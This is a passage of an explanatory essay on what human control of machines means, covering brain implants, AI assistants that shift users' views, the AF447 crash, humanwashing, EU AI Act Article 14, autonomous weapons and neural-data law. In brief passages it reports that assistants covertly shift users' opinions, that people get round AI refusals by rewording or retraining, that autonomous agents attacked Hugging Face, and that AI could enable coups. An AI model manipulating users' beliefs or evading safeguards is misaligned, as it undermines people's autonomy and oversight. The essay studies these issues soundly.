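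The cause is also hard to isolate. Parkinson's disease can itself alter mood and motivation, and doctors often reduce a patient's medication after surgery, which may have the same effect. A person who can suddenly walk again may also want a different life for ordinary reasons. But when a new desire comes and goes with the current, the device is the most likely explanation. A study that never measured patients' values before surgery could also easily miss a change. Gilbert and his colleagues consider the possible changes a serious ethical concern and call for better ways to measure them.

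The cases show that a signal to the brain can change what someone wants, but not that it usually does. No one has connected a device that sends such signals to an AI that chooses them in pursuit of a goal. Shulman doubted that letting an advanced AI read from and write to human brains made sense as a way to keep the AI safe.

### Telling a change of mind from a loss of control

People also change their goals through books, friendships and illness, and few would want a machine that prevented this. Sharma and colleagues accept that technology changes behaviour, and that a person may reasonably defer to someone else's judgement. In their view, the problem begins when her judgements or actions no longer fit her own values, which they think each person has to discover for herself. This doesn't settle how to tell whether someone has discovered a value or acquired it from the machine.

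Suppose the woman deciding about the forest used to oppose the building project but supports it after discussing it with an assistant for a month. One way to judge the change is to ask whether she endorses it on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have wants about their wants. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. On this view, the new goal is hers if she has thought about it and is glad to have it. This test respects her authority over her own life and allows her to change completely.

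Its weakness is that she has to reflect with the mind the assistant has influenced. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them, so asking whether they endorsed their new outlook would have revealed little. The writers in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues may even have misremembered their earlier views. Letting her former self decide would avoid this problem, but a former self with a veto could never learn that she had been wrong. The Dutch patient's doctors found a partial answer by asking him while the device was off, but a person can't switch off the effects of a month of conversation.

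That difficulty leads some people to care more about reversibility. If a person can stop using the assistant and return to her old view, she can compare the two and choose. Being able to go back also limits the damage from an influence that nobody noticed at the time. But reversibility can't be what makes a change legitimate. Someone who learns to read or becomes a parent can't go back, and few would say that she has lost control. A manipulated opinion may fade within a week, but only after the person has voted on it. Reversibility also protects the user only if she controls it, which she doesn't with a brain implant that only the manufacturer can adjust.

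A third answer is that she must be aware of the influence. Someone who knows that an assistant favours development can allow for it, as she would with a lobbyist. Hidden influence seems worse than open argument partly because she can't do this. But Digital Watch reports that people's attitudes shifted even when they were warned about the AI's bias, either before or after they wrote. So knowing about an influence doesn't always enable a person to control its effect on her. Awareness isn't always necessary either, since children absorb most of their values from their families without noticing.

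A more demanding test is whether she would still accept the change if she learned exactly how it came about. This test combines awareness with reflection, and it separates cases that the simpler tests don't. She might be content to learn that the assistant had shown her a survey of the town's housing needs, but she would probably object if she learned that it had favoured development only because a developer paid for its instructions.

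Researchers could test this instead of asking her to imagine it. They would record people's views, then randomly assign them to assistants that lean for or against such projects. Suppose support then reached 60 per cent in one group and 40 per cent in the other. The researchers would tell both groups about the lean, give them the same arguments from both sides, and take the assistants away for a month. If support ended near 50 per cent in both groups, informed reflection would have removed most of the machine's effect. If it was still 58 and 42 per cent, people would hold different views merely because they had been assigned different assistants.

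The changed-goal test of control would miss this. A machine that had led her to support the project would still follow her if she changed her mind again, so she would appear to be fully in charge. The longer experiment can't show which view of the forest is right, and it needs people whose opinions the assistants have not already influenced. Such people will be harder to find as more of the population uses the same few models to write, search and get advice.

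## Who oversees the person who controls the machine?

A machine that follows its operator's wishes exactly, without changing them, may still endanger everyone else. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, wants people to keep "human leadership and ultimate authority" over AI systems. A burglar who tears open a door with a powered exoskeleton has both. His control may protect him from the machine, but it doesn't protect the people in the house.

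### Control by a person and control by people

"Human control" can mean that one person directs a machine, or that the people it affects have a say in how that person uses it. A landlord who programs the locks in his building controls them completely, though his tenants may have no say in how he uses them. Most of the tests described so far concern only the operator, so the landlord would pass them easily.

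Amplification increases the effect of bad choices as well as good ones. Suppose a fraudster writes 20 letters a day by hand and one letter in 500 succeeds, so he finds a victim about every 25 days. If he uses a language model to send 2,000 letters a day at the same success rate, he finds four victims daily. He may still choose every recipient and approve every letter, so the human in the loop is the source of the harm.

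An autonomous system can in principle refuse a request, and developers already train language models to refuse to help with fraud or weapons. A pure amplifier can't refuse, because it has no aims or limits apart from its operator's. A language model that someone uses one sentence at a time can, but its refusals impose limits that the user didn't choose, and whoever sets those limits gains some control over her. Users can also sometimes get around refusals by rewording a request, and anyone who can download a model may be able to train it not to refuse. Autonomy doesn't ensure restraint either, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed.

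Refusal matters most when someone is trying to seize power. Ashby reckoned that a dictator can regulate only as much as one man can, so he needs officials and soldiers to do the rest, and any of them may refuse. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 people to cooperate, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing:

chance that all 100 obey = 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

chance that all 5 obey = 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

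If machines let five people do the work of a hundred, an order is far more likely to be carried out without anyone refusing. Officials don't decide independently, since fear can make them all obey and one refusal can encourage others, but fewer people still means fewer chances for someone to object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check altogether by replacing the people whose cooperation a coup has always needed.

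Their worry applies more to autonomous systems than to coupled ones. An army of 10,000 soldiers in exoskeletons still needs 10,000 people willing to fight, while an army of 10,000 autonomous drones might need only a few commanders. Close coupling therefore helps spread power if each machine needs its own operator, but it helps less if each operator can do the work of many.

### Can amplified people check one another?

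One reply is that amplification does not upset the balance of power if everyone has it, but this depends on who can get the machines. Ten equally strong people each have a tenth of the group's strength, and they still do if machines make all of them ten times as strong. If only one of them has a machine, and it makes him a hundred times as strong, he has 92 per cent of the total.

Wide access is also risky, because some of the people who get the machines will want to hurt others. Xu notes that only a few countries have nuclear expertise, whereas AI development is global and fairly easy to enter. Restricting access would make misuse rarer but would leave people without it weaker relative to those who still had it.

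Even equal access to amplification doesn't protect people where attacking is easier than defending. A neighbour with amplified abilities may catch a burglar but can't reverse a poisoning. Suppose 100 people a year try to cause a disaster, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one disaster that year is about 63 per cent. If better tools triple the number of people able to try, while better defences keep each person's chance of success at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 95 per cent.

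Another reply is that the law already governs people. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster uses a pen or a language model. If he approved every fraudulent letter, a court can punish him, which may deter others. Nobody knows how to deter a machine this way, so this is an advantage of keeping a person in charge. But punishment comes after the harm, and it offers little protection against someone who controls the police and the courts. A court must also work out what the person actually controlled.

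### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that people in automated systems can protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When something goes wrong, the nearest operator takes the blame for events she had limited control over.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without reliable airspeed readings, so it disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane manually. This also shut off the protection that normally keeps pilots from causing a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up.

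One pilot pulled the nose up, although the remedy for a stall is to push it down. The angle at which the wings met the air should have been about 3 degrees. It passed 10 degrees, where a stall begins, and eventually reached 41. At that point the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Two pilots were also moving their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel the other's movements. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

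The pilots could, in theory, have saved the aircraft, and the official inquiry listed their actions among the causes, along with training and the feedback they got from the system. Elish objects that news reports put the pilots first and the other causes further down. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated Airbuses, so they had little practice at what they suddenly had to do.

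Certification also made the pilots look more at fault. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover causes an accident, no part of the certified machine has failed, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

A French lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, but on 21 May 2026 an appeal court in Paris convicted both of involuntary manslaughter. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the appeal court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, a combined total of less than €2,000 for each person killed. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies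 said they would appeal. It also says that Airbus had known of problems with this type of sensor since at least 2002.

So blame doesn't have to stay with the operator, though it took 17 years to shift and may shift again. The court went further than Elish, who treats control as shared among the pilots, the companies and the regulators. She also gives a counterexample in the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months looking for the cause by the time the story became public. Elish examined a few famous accidents and mostly American press coverage, so she shows how blame can shift to an operator but not how often it does.

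Tight coupling makes the person operating the machine the most likely to be blamed. If a woman controlling a robotic arm with a joystick spills hot tea on a visitor, the visitor sees her hand and the arm move together. She may even believe she caused the spill, although the software may have overruled her. A device that recorded her commands and the machine's separately would let an investigator find out which caused it, much as a flight recorder does.

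### Humanwashing

A company can also create a crumple zone in advance, by putting a person into a process and advertising her presence. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their products' environmental benefits. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests safety without explaining what the person can see, when she can step in, or whether doing so makes any difference.

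The law can give companies a reason to use the phrase, because some of the rights in the General Data Protection Regulation apply only to fully automated decisions. Suppose a bank's software rejects 1,000 loan applications a day, and an employee confirms each one in five seconds, taking less than an hour and a half in total. The bank can now claim that a person was involved and can blame her for mistakes, while the applicants may find it harder to use those rights. A regulator might reject the bank's claim, since the UK's Information Commissioner says human input has to be meaningful. But Wilson and colleagues complain that companies rarely explain how they make it meaningful. They quote the researcher Ben Green, who warns that oversight policies let government agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

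Wilson and colleagues also object to the word "loop". A loan decision has no feedback path like the one in a robot's control system, so they think the metaphor hides what the employee does. This objection doesn't apply to power steering, exoskeletons or brain-controlled cursors, which do contain loops. Their makers could still mislead people by saying the user is in control when software controls most of the movement.

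The paper makes an argument rather than reporting a study, and its authors plan to examine later how often staff overrule AI systems. Meanwhile, they suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what the evidence for it is. A company selling a coupled device could answer with a changed-goal test, which checks whether the outcome changes when the user's goal does. If it doesn't, the people around the user can infer very little about their safety from her presence.

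### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's version that includes the amendments of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, even under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and so to protect bystanders as well as the operator. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them in or leave them to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

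Article 14 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Several items are awkward for someone who is tightly coupled to the machine:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Difficulty for a tightly coupled operator |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it for faults | She is busy with the task, and the machine may act faster than she can follow |
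| Stay aware of automation bias | She may know about the tendency and still give in to it |
| Interpret the output correctly | She may see the situation only through the machine |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Her command may have too little weight, and she can't take back a blow |
| Stop the system in a safe state | An exoskeleton that freezes in mid-stride may fall over |

None of this rules out compliance. Article 14 requires a system to enable human oversight but not to guarantee its success, and it doesn't require the overseer to be the operator. A hospital could have a therapist with a stop button watch a patient use a robotic arm. Neither of them could react within a few hundredths of a second, so the manufacturer would still have to limit the arm's speed and force beforehand. With such limits and a second person, a tightly coupled system could probably meet the requirements,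 though this would be much harder with an operator working alone.

The article requires a second person in only one case, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, so the rule may not apply to some of the most powerful users.

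Another weakness, according to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, is that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between provider and deployer. A provider can describe the bias in a manual, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer must handle per hour.

None of these duties applies yet. Most would have taken effect in August 2026, but the Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as machinery and medical devices. The later date would probably apply to a high-risk exoskeleton or brain implant.

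The Act also doesn't treat someone who uses AI for private, non-professional purposes as a deployer. If that person uses it to hurt others, the victims have to rely on criminal law.

### Human control of weapons

The AI Act excludes systems built or used only for military purposes. Governments have instead discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. The person who activated it may not know what it will hit, when or where.

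A machine can do most of the flying without having this power. In September 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch off the software but never needed to during the dogfights. If that was the aircraft's closing speed, the safety pilots had a little over a second to notice a mistake and act.

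For the flying, the safety pilots were what Baum and Laux call a switch, and they had very little time to act. A pilot could still be a gate for the weapons. DARPA's idea was that software would handle the close manoeuvring while the pilot managed the wider battle, and she could keep the decision to fire. But she would rely on the aircraft's sensors and software to identify her target. If they misidentified a civilian plane and she hit it, she could easily become the system's moral crumple zone, taking the blame for its error.

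The governments' experts agreed on a report on 4 September 2026. Their chair said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of war, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Governments read this requirement differently. Austria said that people must always remain in control of such weapons. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye says the wording does not require "constant direct human control" during every phase of a weapon's use.

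A commander might exercise control before an attack, by limiting it to one hour and an area of open sea, or during the attack, by approving each target. Limits set beforehand may be enough if the situation is unlikely to change. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army temporarily uses to carry troops. A weapon that attacks the bus after it has returned to civilian use would kill civilians. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and ban autonomous weapons that target people.

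The treaty's members met in Geneva in November, finishing early on the 21st, and gave the experts two more years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Nearly 100 countries supported binding rules, but opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel, and any member can block a decision, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that, according to a growing number of reports, autonomous weapons were already in use, and that they could erode accountability.

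Human control would not make an attack lawful. A commander who orders a massacre and approves every shot has complete control, but the law of war forbids the massacre whatever weapon he uses. A rule on human control can supplement that law by making him easier to prosecute, because he can't say that the machine chose the targets. The ICRC also warns that criminals and terrorists, who are outside any army's discipline, might acquire or modify autonomous weapons that target people. They are unlikely to obey a treaty, so governments would have to keep the weapons out of their hands.

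### Who may use a person's brain data

The operator may need protection too, especially if her machine reads signals from her brain. In 2021 Chile changed its constitution to require the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later a former senator, Guido Girardi, relied on the amendment in a case against Emotiv, an American company that had sold him a headset for recording brain signals. Emotiv had kept his data for research. Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete the data and held that such research needed his specific consent.

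Several US states have added neural data to their privacy laws, including Colorado and California in 2024 and Montana and Connecticut in 2025, but the protections differ. Colorado generally requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, but its definition includes neural data only if it is used or intended to be used to identify a person. The requirement therefore might not apply to a headset maker that used neural data only to detect whether customers were bored. California's law has no such condition, but it gives people a right to limit certain uses of their data instead of requiring consent first.

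California's definition of neural data also excludes anything a company infers from other kinds of information. If an implant detects that a woman is anxious, the law protects the recording as neural data, but only ordinary privacy rules apply when a language model infers her anxiety from what she types. Far more people are now coupled to AI through text than through electrodes, so laws about brain data don't cover the most common way for a machine to infer what someone is thinking.

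In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, and for explicit consent and transparency. It advises against non-medical use by children, whose brains are still developing, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity. The recommendation doesn't bind governments, so a worker can't rely on it in court unless her country turns it into law.

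These rules deal mainly with companies and employers that collect brain data. They offer less protection against a state that wants to use implants for coercion, because a state can usually exempt itself. A constitutional right like Chile's is harder to set aside.

Mental privacy may also conflict with holding people responsible. If a brain-controlled arm injures someone, recordings of the user's brain signals could show whether she or the software caused the movement. The same recordings might reveal that she was tired, frightened or angry. A manufacturer could avoid most of this conflict by designing the arm to store only the decoded command and the software's own command, and to overwrite both after a few hours unless there had been an accident. Investigators could then compare the two commands without seeing the raw signals, though they would have to trust that the decoder had read her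 intention correctly.
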